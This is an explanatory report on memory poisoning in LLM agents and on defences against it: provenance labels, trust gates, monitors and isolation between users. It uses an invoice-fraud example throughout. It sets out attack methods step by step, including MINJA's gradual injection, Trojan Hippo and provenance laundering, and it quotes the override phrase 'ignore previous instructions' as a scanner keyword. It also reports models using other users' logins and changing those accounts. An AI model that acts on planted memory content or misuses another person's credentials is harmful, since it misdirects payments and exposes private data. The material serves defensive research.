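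The rule against re-ingesting the agent's own outputs addresses a later stage of the attack by keeping the record of the April payment out of trusted memory. But a strict reading of the rule conflicts with the way many agents work, because summaries and extracted facts are themselves model outputs. OWASP limits the rule to automatic re-ingestion into trusted memory, so a developer could comply by saving the agent's summaries but treating them as unverified. The agent's memory would then need at least two levels of trust, and something other than the model would have to decide when an entry moves to a higher level.

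Velida ran into this problem with Biotrackr, whose assistant saves the text of its replies and the names of the tools it used, but never their raw results. This keeps poisoned results out of the database, at least in their original form. But when a user reopens an old conversation, the assistant's earlier replies go back into the model's context, which Velida recognises as a kind of re-ingestion. If the accounts assistant worked this way, it would save its own reply stating the supplier's new account number, though not the supplier's document.

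#### Choices the list leaves to the developer

The nine mitigations contain no time limits, trust thresholds or error rates. Developers have to choose these, and their choices may determine whether a control works. Velida suggests that stored conversations expire after 90 days. Sample code for trust scores starts each message at 1.0 by default, reduces the score by about 1% a day and drops unverified messages once they fall below 0.5, so an unverified message would remain available for about 69 days. Under either setting, a false entry from March would still be in memory for a payment in April.

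The sample scanner for content validation is equally limited. It looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "credit card". Velida offers it as a starting point and suggests an AI classifier for stronger protection of model outputs. Still, a developer who installed the scanner could reasonably say that the agent scans what it saves.

Biotrackr also suggests which mitigations are easy to adopt. It already had limited access rights, a separate database partition for each session, and encryption, which came with the database at no extra effort. It did not scan messages before saving them, set an expiry date for stored conversations, score entries for trust, raise alerts about unusual activity or test the agent with poisoned histories. These missing controls include most of those that might catch a false entry written by the agent itself. Velida considers some of the gaps acceptable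 in a project with a single user, and one side project cannot represent the industry.

Sotiropoulos narrows OWASP's list in a similar way on a slide of key mitigations for all ten risks. The slide reduces the advice on memory to isolation, encryption and validation before storage, with a warning against letting outside data enter memory unvalidated. It omits expiry, rollback of memory and the two-factor rule, so its advice is much closer to ordinary data protection than OWASP's nine mitigations are.

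### Advice from Microsoft and AWS

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory*, published in June 2026, describes the protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, and sets out five principles for designing memory systems. The post is mainly for customers and their security teams. Microsoft says the features depend on configuration, licensing and availability, and gives no test results for them.

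The principles are more precise about memory than the agencies' guide. Software should save a memory only when it reflects the user's legitimate intent, suits the purpose of the service and carries metadata about its origin. Deterministic systems should control who can access which memories, because "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". Software should check a memory again for relevance, freshness and tampering each time it retrieves it. Security teams should be able to see what changed in memory, when, why and from where. Users should be able to review, edit and delete what the system remembers about them.

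The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents consider the trust level of a data source. Under the principle about boundaries, this is a weakness in their approach to context, because it leaves the judgement to the model, which is the part an attacker is trying to mislead. Elsewhere in the guide, the agencies recommend limits that an agent cannot override, but only on its permissions and actions.

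Microsoft illustrates the risk with a hypothetical attack based on cases that researchers had reported to the company. A user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant saves the attacker's content to its memory, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. The accounts assistant saved the false number in the same session that it read the document. In Microsoft's example, the assistant writes to memory days after reading the document, so a check limited to the documents open at the time of the write could miss the connection.

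In Copilot, classifiers inspect content for prompt injection and remove anything malicious before it is saved. A second check, called Task Adherence, compares each explicit memory write with what the user was trying to do. This might stop a save the user didn't want. It would be less useful for an assistant whose job includes keeping supplier records, because saving a bank account number would match the user's intent.

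Copilot also records memory updates in an organisation's audit log, where security analysts can search for them and set up alerts. Microsoft says analysts can currently use these records to see that a memory changed. Its goal is full traceability, from the original content to the memory to its effect on later conversations.

Microsoft is less specific about removing bad memories. Copilot's memories follow the same retention rules as other data in Microsoft 365, and administrators can search for and remove them with existing compliance tools. OWASP recommends distinguishing between verified and unverified memories, but these rules don't. The post also doesn't cover restoring a memory store to an earlier state. An organisation can delete an entry it knows is bad, but if it knows only roughly when an attack took place, it would have to find every affected entry.

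AWS offers more practical instructions for developers who build agents with its services. It recommends giving each agent its own access role, restricted to the parts of the memory store it needs. The agent's code should apply the same limits when it retrieves data, so that a mistake in one layer doesn't expose another customer's data. For sensitive records, AWS suggests storing a cryptographic code with each entry to reveal later tampering. In the accounts example, the cryptographic code would still match because nobody altered the entry after the assistant wrote it.

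AWS warns developers against checking content only at the public interface, because false content can also enter memory through tool outputs, messages between agents and memory consolidation, in which software merges or condenses existing entries. OWASP's recommendation to scan all new writes implicitly covers these routes, but developers could easily overlook consolidation if they think of a write as something a user submits. AWS also warns that attackers may encode or disguise their text so that a keyword filter misses it but the model can still interpret it.

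For high-stakes outputs, AWS also suggests having another model check a statement against the original context before the agent saves it. It advises developers to tag each memory with a confidence score and the result of the check. This can catch a summary that overstates its source, the kind of drift that Lin and colleagues warn about. The false account number would still pass, because the assistant copied it correctly from the document. It would then be tagged as supported by the evidence, and a person reviewing the store later might leave it there for that reason.

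### Coverage of the main controls

The table compares the agencies' guide, OWASP's nine mitigations and Microsoft's post. "Specific" means the publisher applies the control to memory. "General" means the publisher recommends something similar for agents or their data but gives no rule specifically for memory. The table omits AWS because its pages are instructions for using particular services.

The marks record coverage, not effectiveness. OWASP is marked "specific" in every row, yet most of its nine mitigations would leave the false account number in place. Coverage still matters to an organisation choosing a document to work from. An organisation that relied on the agencies' guide alone would have to write its own rules for memory, and nothing in the guide would prompt it to consider expiry.

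| Control | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | OWASP, ASI06 | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | General: agents should weigh the trust level of data sources, and logs should record what they retrieve | Specific: require a source for stored content and score entries for trust | Specific: save each memory with metadata about its origin |
| Isolation | General: separate high-risk agents and restrict their access | Specific: separate sessions, subject areas and customers | Specific: use deterministic systems to separate users, agents and customer organisations |
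| Expiry | Absent: time limits apply only to credentials and delegated tasks | Specific: expire or decay unverified memory | General: apply the retention rules used for other Microsoft 365 data |
| Write screening | General: validate and filter all agent inputs | Specific: scan every new memory write before saving it | Specific: filter for prompt injection and compare explicit writes with the user's intent |
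| Later review | General: monitor memory interactions for anomalies | Specific: look for suspicious updates and weigh trust at retrieval | Specific: recheck memories at retrieval and log changes |
| Rollback | General: return the system to known-good behaviour | Specific: keep snapshots and support rollback and quarantine | Absent: users and administrators can delete memories, but the post describes no way to restore an earlier state |

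## Recording where an entry came from and limiting what it can do

OWASP and Microsoft both recommend saving each memory with a label that records its source. A label alone would not have stopped the accounts assistant in April, because the assistant would still have found the false account number. The label helps only if it stays correct when the assistant rewrites a document in its own words, and if software outside the model enforces it.

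### What a provenance tag contains

A complete provenance tag records the content's source, who or what wrote the entry, the time, the session, a trust level, and any earlier entries it was derived from. The source and the writer differ whenever an agent takes notes on something it has read, though they are easy to confuse. The table shows correct tags for the false account number and for the payment record that the assistant might save in April.

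| Field | Supplier's account number | Record of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The supplier's document | The payment system's receipt and the stored account number |
| Writer | The accounts assistant | The accounts assistant |
| Time | March | April |
| Session | 10 | 14 |
| Trust level | Untrusted | Trusted that a payment took place, untrusted on whose account it is |
| Earlier entries | None | The March entry |

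Existing systems record different parts of this. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system with four provenance fields: the agent that created the entry, the protocol it used, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes. In the accounts example, all four fields would describe the assistant, which has a good record, and none would identify the supplier's document.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tag for each memory that records its source, a trust level, a history of how software has transformed the content, and a flag for anything that came from outside. The platform fills in these fields, and the model cannot change them. Writing "the user confirmed this" in a memory's text has no effect on its tag.

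### What software can do with a tag

Some systems keep tags only so that people can investigate later. SuperLocalMemory's tags let an investigator isolate everything that a particular agent wrote. NeuroTaint, a tool described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), records where data came from, saves that record when a session ends, and restores it in a later session. An auditor can then connect a report written on Thursday to a document that the agent read on Monday. These tags would help the company find out why its money went to the wrong account.

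A system can also use trust to decide which memories to rely on or retrieve first, as OWASP recommends. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests Nous, a system that limits how far a low-trust source can change existing memories. When a web source falsely claimed that a project had switched to a different database, a simple memory always accepted the claim, but Nous never did. In that test, however, the false claim was competing with a true one. If the accounts assistant has never paid this supplier before, the attacker's number may be the only match for the supplier's name, and a search will return it however low it ranks.

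When a trusted tool picked up the same false claim from the attacker and passed it on, the claim fooled Nous every time. Nous resisted it again only when the claim kept its original untrusted label through the tool. The researchers consider this tracking essential but leave building it to future work.

The strictest option is to stop an untrusted entry from determining a consequential action, such as a payment or a password change. The memory company Zep tells developers in *Memory security best practices* that "Memory is evidence for a decision" and never permission to act. Zep also warns that labels don't make it safe to put retrieved text among the model's privileged instructions. The developer's own application has to decide whether an action can go ahead.

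Xu and colleagues built a gate that does this. It sorts actions into five types and sets a minimum trust level for each. Information from an outside source is enough to support reading. Navigation requires support from the user's own history, while purchases, credential changes and other actions with outside effects require something the user has confirmed. Under these rules, the assistant could mention the new account number to its user but could not send money to it without confirmation.

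*MemSecBench* (2026) distinguishes two mistakes that the accounts assistant makes together. The assistant treats a low-authority memory as authoritative, and it makes a payment based on that memory without enough validation. A gate can prevent the payment even if the model still treats the memory as authoritative.

### How a summary loses the source

Suppose the supplier's document reads, "Our bank details have changed. Please use this account from now on." The assistant saves a shorter note with the label "Supplier's account number" and the number. The note is accurate, but it doesn't show that the number came from a document an attacker could edit. If the memory software fills in the tag by checking which program called it, the tag will list the assistant as the source.

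Xu and colleagues call this memory provenance laundering. In one example, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow when setting up monitoring, and the agent stores the recommendation as the user's own workflow. They had six models write memories. On office and banking tasks, 96% to 100% of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's history, a normal workflow or something similarly authoritative, even where few attacks later succeeded. These rates come from a careless design, in which the prompt asked for helpful memories without asking the model to track sources.

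Laundering can happen without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested ordinary summarisers and memory compressors on claims of authorisation marked as unverified. The compressors kept the claim but dropped the marking in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The summarisers did so in 10% to 13%. All five models used as compressors were fairly small, and larger ones might drop the marking less often.

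*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that once an entry's source is lost, checking the text later can't recover it. Xu and colleagues' attempt to filter for signs of an outside origin after summarisation failed for this reason. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that compaction makes the problem harder. A memory manager decides whether each item is worth saving, so a developer can add a check there, but compaction has to process the whole context window and loses the distinctions between the items in it.

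A cautious developer could give the entire summary the trust level of its least trusted source. One supplier's document would then lower the trust of everything the user had typed in that session. Xu and colleagues apply the rule to individual claims instead:

auth(q, m) ≤ min{auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}

Here q is a claim in memory m, such as the supplier's account number, and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it. The claim can have no more authority than the weakest of those observations, unless the platform records a specific event that raises it. The account number would stay untrusted, while a payment date the user typed would keep its higher trust level. This requires software that can match each claim to its supporting observations. When the match is ambiguous, the gate keeps every candidate observation and uses the lowest trust level among them.

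### What a signature proves

AWS suggests storing an HMAC with sensitive entries, which is a code that software computes from the entry and a secret key. To check the entry later, the software computes the code again and compares the two. A match shows that someone with the key produced the code and that the entry has not changed since.

The assistant's own software holds the key, so a match proves only that the assistant wrote the false entry, not that the supplier's document was genuine. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) finds a similar limit in SMSR, a system that signs entries to prevent unauthorised writes. An entry from a legitimate writer still passes the check after the user has revoked it.

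Signatures help detect direct tampering. A signature could reveal a change like MemoryTrap's, in which hostile code overwrote the memory files, provided that the code could not use the signing key. If the signature covers the tag as well as the text, it also prevents an attacker from changing "untrusted" to "trusted" without detection. But it cannot reveal that the software recorded the wrong source when it created the entry.

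### Keeping an agent's outputs out of trusted memory

OWASP's rule against automatic re-ingestion is meant to keep an agent from supplying evidence for its own mistakes. Without it, the accounts assistant might have ten payment records by the end of the year that seem to confirm the false account number, though all ten depend on the same altered document.

A system that raises an entry's trust level when other entries agree with it would rate the false number higher each month. The field for earlier entries prevents this by letting software trace the payment records back to the document and count them as one source. The assistant can still save the payment record, which the company needs for other purposes, as long as the record doesn't raise the trust level of its account number.

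The rule also applies when an agent only rewords its memories. A reworded note contains no new evidence, so it should inherit the original note's trust level.

### Fixing authority when an entry is written

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) presents a design called TMA-NM that applies these ideas. It uses a monitor, which is software outside the model that handles every memory write and every consequential action. Louck says the design draws on the older Biba and Clark–Wilson models of data integrity.

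When content arrives, the monitor labels it according to the channel it came through and ignores anything the content claims about itself. The label determines what the entry may do:

- Content from the user or a trusted tool may support an action.
- The agent's own notes may inform its reasoning.
- Content from any other outside source may not support an action, though the agent can still mention it in an answer and say where it came from.

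Anything the agent derives from untrusted content stays untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks. The monitor labels a tool's output based only on the tool's inputs, so it doesn't need to inspect what happens inside the tool. If the agent passes an untrusted account number to a trusted formatting tool, for example, the monitor labels the result untrusted.

Before a consequential action, the monitor identifies the value that matters for security, which in a payment is the recipient's account. It then goes through these checks:

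1. If no untrusted memory led to the value, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent, trusted sources confirm the value, raise the memory's trust and allow the action.
3. If the user has just authorised this exact action, use up the authorisation and allow it.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. Louck's example is an internal register and a bank confirmation. A user's authorisation works once, for one tool, value and amount, so software can't swap in a different account after the user approves the payment. The monitor also keeps a tamper-evident log of its decisions.

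In the accounts example, the supplier's document is labeled untrusted when it arrives, and the assistant's note gets the same label. In April, neither the company's register nor the bank confirms that the attacker's account belongs to the supplier, so the monitor blocks the payment and the user has to decide.

This depends on the company treating the document as untrusted. If its document system is on the list of trusted tools, the altered document arrives with a trusted label and the payment passes the first check. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk, and argues that requiring two sources limits the damage. But in the published algorithm, that requirement applies only when an untrusted memory led to the value. So a company would have to list as trusted only those tools whose contents outsiders can't edit.

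### What the proofs cover

Louck's central concept is malleability. Let D be a defence that gives each memory x a trust level, and let τ be a change that an attacker can bring about without the consent of anyone trusted. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

The attacker can raise a memory's trust level by transforming it. Louck considers three such transformations: having the agent summarise the content, passing it through a trusted tool, and planting several untrusted entries that agree with one another.

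Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach, to prove results about malleability. The small model had three memory slots, allowed at most two sessions and required two confirming sources. In this model, an attacker could defeat any gate that judges content, or links inferred from content, by having the agent write the untrusted text, paraphrase it and act on it. The model also reached an unsafe state when entries were written without origin labels. All 3,270 reachable states were safe once the model included those labels and the rules for raising trust.

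A real agent has far more than three memories, so Louck identified a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The checker confirmed this for the small model, and Louck argues by hand that the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of memories or sessions. Louck leaves a fully machine-checked proof of the general case to future work.

All these results assume that the monitor labels each piece of content correctly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, cautions that this design "assumes the provenance signal is itself trustworthy". The proofs rule out an attack by paraphrase, but they don't establish which of a company's systems deserve a trusted label.

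### How the design performed

Louck tested the design on eight models from six developers and compared it with other defences. These included a content judge, which uses a language model to look for malicious memories, and lineage tracking, which follows the links between an entry and the material it came from. Louck built versions of both for the tests.

One set of tests reproduced four published attacks. MemMorph disguises records as technical facts to change which tool an agent chooses. MemoryGraft plants false records of past successes. Trojan Hippo uses one tool call to plant an instruction that later makes the agent send private data to the attacker. The fourth attack installs a hidden trigger through ordinary conversation. The table shows how often each attack caused the harmful action.

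| Attack | No defence | Lineage tracking | Content judge | Louck's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Hippo | 78% | 78% | 44% | 0% |
| MemoryGraft | 41% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| MemMorph | 27% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Conversational Trojan | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 38.2% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |

Louck's design allowed none of the attacks in 1,152 trials. Agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks with the design, the same number as without any defence, so it did not stop the attacks by blocking ordinary work.

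Lineage tracking had no effect on the Trojan Hippo attack. It had stopped some other attacks by detecting a conflict with a trusted register, but here no register held a correct value that the attacker's address would contradict. The content judge missed many of the poisoned memories because they looked harmless. In a separate test on laundered memories, Louck varied the judge's blocking threshold. When the threshold let every legitimate action through, 25.9% of the attacks also succeeded. The judge stopped all the attacks only when the threshold was strict enough to block everything.

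Waiting did not help the attacker, because an entry's origin label persists across sessions. With up to eight sessions between the poisoning and the attempted action, the attack success rate stayed at 0%, compared with 51% to 61% for an undefended agent.

Louck also removed parts of the design one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as against an undefended agent: 44% for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for those written with knowledge of the defence. Without the rules for raising trust, no attacks succeeded, but the agent's score on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rates nor the task score.

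The test most relevant to summarising used Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. The monitor kept its labels in a separate record, where Mem0 could not change them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without the defence and in none with it. In both cases, 95 of 96 legitimate actions went ahead. The test covered only two attack scenarios, but it shows that a label can survive rewriting if the software keeps it outside the text.

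The zeros are less surprising than they look because the gate follows a fixed rule and the tests label the attacker's content as untrusted from the start. Given that label, the gate blocks the action no matter how persuasive the text is. The trials show that Louck implemented the rule correctly and that it still allows legitimate work, but they don't measure how often a company would label its own systems correctly.

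It can also be hard to work out which memory an agent relied on. In one supporting study, Louck's monitor identified the memory by matching text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade it by disguising the value to be matched. An attacker might also evade the monitor by splitting an account number across several memories for the model to reassemble.

The design also doesn't stop an agent from giving a false answer. The accounts assistant could tell its user the attacker's account number, and the user could type it into the payment request. The monitor would then treat the number as coming from the user.

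### Evidence from other groups

Louck designed the system, built the defences it was compared with and ran the tests. The code is public, but no other group appears to have repeated the work. Two other teams have built similar systems, and each has tested its own.

Xu and colleagues report that no unauthorised high-risk action got past their gate as long as the provenance records were intact. Without reliable provenance, the gate stopped attacks only by rejecting harmless actions too. This supports Louck's finding that the gate and the labels depend on each other.

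*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design that trusts only what the user types and what someone explicitly confirms, so output from a company's own document system starts as untrusted. The main model can't read untrusted memories. A second model with no access to tools searches the store, while the main model receives a handle, a reference that it can pass to a tool without seeing the content.

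Before an untrusted value can reach the main model or a sensitive tool, a confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Jiang and colleagues proved that every value in a sensitive action must come from the user's typing or from an earlier confirmation of that exact value for that exact tool. They checked the single-user part of the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. That part covers interactions of any length, so it goes further than Louck's checks on a small model, but it also assumes that source labels are correct.

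Jiang and colleagues tested the system on Trojan Hippo, using language models to make the decisions at the gate, and recorded no successful attacks. Without the defense, their results differed widely from Louck's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack with every memory system they tried, while Kimi K2.5 failed in up to 80% of cases. Louck's 78% is an average for one set of models and one test setup, and a company's risk could be much higher or lower.

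### The cost of distrusting outside sources

Much useful memory comes from sources that these designs treat as untrusted. An accounts assistant learns from invoices, and a personal assistant learns from emails. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a test, run while building a memory benchmark, in which a model was given the complete record and 220 questions about it. The model failed five of them because it declined to state facts that appeared only in text by someone other than the user, such as a relative's email. That caution would protect the model from a planted fact, but it also leads the model to withhold true information.

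Limiting the influence of low-trust sources does more harm when an untrusted source is correcting a mistake. In tests of Nous, it cut accuracy on true corrections from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the information was noisiest. A genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks can look exactly like an attacker's and has the same origin label, so someone has to check the account number against another source.

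Louck's design allows this automatically when two independent sources are available. Louck reports a 100% success rate for legitimate actions, but only in cases where trusted sources had confirmed the value. When only one source was available, the system always asked the user. Louck doesn't know how often companies have two suitable sources for routine decisions. A small firm might have only the supplier's documents and its own record of past payments, and both could contain the same false number.

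A person then has to decide, and may approve requests by habit. OWASP (2025) lists this misplaced trust as a separate risk, ASI09, in which confident, polished explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a real user into confirming something, treating them as a matter for the design of the confirmation screen.

How long an approval lasts also matters. Louck's authorisations expire after one use, which limits the damage from a careless click, but users get more requests and may approve them less carefully as a result. In PerMIT, an approved value can be reused with the same tool indefinitely, for any purpose or amount. Users see fewer prompts, but one mistaken approval in April would let the assistant keep paying the attacker.

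Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing approval by habit. They set the gate to accept every request, and Trojan Hippo still succeeded in only 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but no people took part, and the researchers did not isolate which part of the system kept the rate low. Trojan Hippo also differs from the accounts example because it tries to make an agent send data that the user never asked it to send. In the accounts example, the user has asked for a payment and the task needs an account number, so a gate that accepts everything would let the false one through.

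Handing the decision to another model reduces the number of prompts, but it can make the agent less useful. With Kimi K2.5 as the main model, PerMIT scored 90 out of 100 on a combined measure of useful abilities when the gate always decided correctly, but 50 when a small Qwen model decided. Like a person, a model at the gate can see the account number, the user's request and the name of the supplier's document, but none of these shows whether the number is right.

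A more useful prompt would show that the account number came from a document the assistant read in March and differs from the one the company used before. The user could then call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

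## Separating the memories of users, sessions and agents

Isolation limits which requests can return a memory entry, while a gate like Louck's controls what the entry may do after a search has returned it. Isolation is a strong defence against an attacker who has an account on the same service as the victim, but it doesn't help with the accounts attack, which stays within one user's memory.

### Where the boundaries run

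A service can separate memories at several levels. An organisation boundary separates the companies that use the service, known as tenants. A user boundary separates colleagues within a company. A project boundary separates one person's projects, and a session boundary separates one conversation from the next. An agent boundary separates agents that work for the same people, such as one that reads documents and one that makes payments.

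Most products separate memories in several ways. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account, and ChatGPT's business workspaces also separate memories by organisation. Mem0 lets developers limit a memory by user, agent, session and application.

Developers enforce a boundary in three main ways:

- **Separate stores.** Each user or company has its own database or collection, so a search cannot reach anyone else's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest isolation, but storage and complexity grow with every boundary.
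- **Partition keys.** Everyone uses one database, which keeps each user's entries in a section of their own. Every read and write has to name the section.
- **Filters.** All the entries sit together with owner labels, and the software returns only those that match the user. Mem0 works this way.

A filter can run during the search or after it. If it runs afterwards, the search fetches the closest matches from all users' entries, then the software drops those the user isn't allowed to see. This is easy to build, but if the filter fails, the model can receive other users' entries.

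Filtering results by user after the search can also lose the user's own entries, because other people's entries take up places in the results. In *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), such a search found all the relevant passages in a store of 100 passages and 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000.

When the software does apply the boundary, the method it uses may matter less. In MemLeak, a study by Lin and colleagues with synthetic users, three methods each stopped one user's request from revealing another's entries: partitioning the store, filtering by owner, and checking the owner of the returned text.

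### Why the model shouldn't choose the filter

Some agents let the model choose whose memory to search. An attacker could put a line in a document telling the model to search another user's entries, or the model could pick the wrong user by mistake. A filter outside the model instead uses the identity from the user's login, which text in the context window can't change.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a design in which the model decides when to look up a preference and what to search for, but the surrounding software sets which user the lookup is for.

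Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested an outside filter in their own open-source system. They set up three imaginary departments with 100 documents each and sent 300 queries from one department about another's material. The filter reduced the share of queries that returned something the user had no right to see from between 98% and 100% to zero. They also tried 90 prompt injections, such as false claims to be an administrator. These retrieved other departments' documents in 62% to 80% of cases without the filter and in none with it, because the permission check doesn't depend on the prompt.

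The filter worked equally well whether the user's application or the server ran the agent. But a compromised application could call an unfiltered search instead, so Arceo and Narsing recommend running the agent on the server. Filtering made the search about 19 milliseconds slower, and running the agent on the server added about three seconds to each request in their setup. Their guarantee assumes that every document has the right owner label from the start.

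The alternative to separating memories is to show the model everyone's entries and rely on it to use the right ones. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this without an attacker, using a pool of 763 past logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved included another user's login.

The models rarely used these logins. DeepSeek's model used them in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in 3 of 60 with another. The researchers then built a harder test, which removed the user's own login for one app and presented another person's login as the user's. All seven models used the wrong login in at least 80% of runs. They also changed the other person's account in up to 43% of runs, depending on the model.

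Labelling each login with its owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 matched runs to 1, but a wrong name on the label brought much of the misuse back. For this reason, So and colleagues treat owner names as a second layer of protection. Across the 54 retrieval setups they compared, only partitioning the store by user kept other people's logins from reaching the model.

### Caches, indexes and other ways round

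Even when users have separate memory stores, an attacker can change the answers they receive through a shared semantic cache. Many services use this kind of cache to save money. It stores the answer to one question and reuses it for later questions with a similar meaning. An attacker can write a question that the cache treats as equivalent to the victim's, and *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the victim can then receive the answer to the attacker's question.

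*LaCache* (2026) proposes a defence that uses the opening of the stored answer as an extra signal, because an attacker has less control over the answer than over the question. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) suggests the simpler remedy of not sharing caches between users.

A shared document index is harder to give up, because employees often need the same documents. Suppose a company gives each employee a separate memory but keeps one common index, which contains the supplier's altered document. Any employee's assistant can read the document and save the false number, so every memory could end up poisoned even though the memories are separate.

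Other gaps come from ordinary programming mistakes. AgentMemory, a memory product, failed a test of isolation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), and according to a later bug report, a shared search function did not filter results by agent. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that was supposed to separate groups of agents within a company, but checked only the agent's company when an agent requested an entry by its ID. After a fix, the service refused all 36 unauthorized requests.

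Memory software can also remove the separation between users when it rewrites an entry. In an example from *Entity-Collision* (2026), Alice tells her agent that she is meeting Mallory at three o'clock. The software extracts this as a fact but leaves the owner field blank, which the system treats as permission for everyone to read the fact. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user and fixed it with one line of code. *Always-On Agents* gives the general rule that a write to shared memory may keep or narrow an entry's scope but must never silently widen it.

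### MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user

MINJA, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is the best-known attack that isolation should stop. The paper, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who can only send requests and read the replies, like any other user. The agent keeps one memory for all its users, where it saves past requests along with its reasoning. For each new request, it retrieves the most similar past ones as worked examples.

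In their hospital example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, begins its reasoning with "Data of A saved under B", and answers with B's data. The software saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a slightly shorter claim. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples and repeats the switch.
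4. After several rounds the claim is gone. The saved question now looks normal, but the reasoning saved with it still switches the patients.
5. Another user asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the poisoned records and copies their reasoning.

The gradual shortening matters because the agent retrieves records by comparing questions, and a question with a strange claim attached would match the victim's question less closely.

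Dong and colleagues tested a health-record agent, a shopping agent and a general question-answering agent. On average, the agents produced the poisoned reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and later for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for switching patients to 98.9% for switching products with GPT-4o. Two of the three agents saved every answer, right or wrong, which made the attack easier.

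TechRadar says the results came from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, but the main experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The three models it names come from a later paper on health-record agents.

The attack depends on users sharing a memory. If each user had a separate store, the attacker's records would go into the attacker's own memory, and the victim's request would never retrieve them. Dong and colleagues state that they assume a shared memory and defend this as common practice. As one example, they cite a ChatGPT setting that they say lets users share saved memories. That claim is hard to reconcile with the account-level separation that *Isolated but Exposed* describes.

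They also argue that an attacker could get around isolation by hijacking someone's account. That is possible, but the attacker would have to steal an account for each victim, whereas MINJA can reach everyone from one ordinary account. Their own recommendations to developers include memory isolation.

### Does MINJA work in a busy system?

Some organisations share memory on purpose. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied a health-record agent whose memory serves all the staff, because one clinician's past queries can help another. They argued that the original tests of the attack were too favourable to the attacker, and repeated it with legitimate entries already in memory, four of them general health queries and two about the targeted patient.

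| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per request | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The attacker planted two queries in the first two rows and four in the last two. Doubling the number of planted queries made no significant difference by itself, but retrieving more entries gave the poisoned ones more chances to appear. A low attack success rate here doesn't mean the memory is clean, because Llama accepted nearly all the poisoned entries even when the rate was zero.

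Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records, but this is a long extrapolation from a test with six records, one pair of patients and one question. Dong and colleagues tried nine pairs of patients on the same kind of task, and success ranged from 43% to 77% across the pairs.

The original tests were also less artificial than the criticism suggests. The health-record agent started with four legitimate entries, and 50 ordinary queries were mixed in with the attacker's, though none concerned the targeted patient. The later study added entries about that patient, gave the attacker far fewer attempts, and compared questions by counting differing letters, whereas the original mostly compared their meaning. Any of these changes could have lowered the success rate.

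Dong and colleagues had found a similar weakness. When they raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate at switching patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but its success rate at switching medications or products stayed above 80%. A well-used memory therefore protects some tasks much better than others, and a hospital couldn't rely on it in place of isolation.

### When the victim's own agent writes the entry

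The attacker in the accounts example needs no login, because the assistant itself saves the false number in its own user's store. *ClawMMU* (2026) gives almost the same example with a forged invoice, and the attacks in *Hidden in Memory* worked the same way.

Even perfect isolation between users does not prevent the accounts attack. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) sets a strict standard called non-interference, under which nothing one user does can affect the agent's work for another, and the attack doesn't violate it.

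In the tests reported in *MemPoison* (2026), poison that arrived through tool results or other agents corrupted the agent's behaviour more often than poison in user input did.

Isolation limits how far one bad entry can spread. An entry in a memory shared by 200 employees exposes all of them, while one in a per-user store exposes only that user. To estimate how many would be affected, suppose each employee makes one request to pay the supplier. Dash and colleagues found that fabricated facts on HERMES were stored 65% of the time and, once stored, had a later effect 42% of the time.

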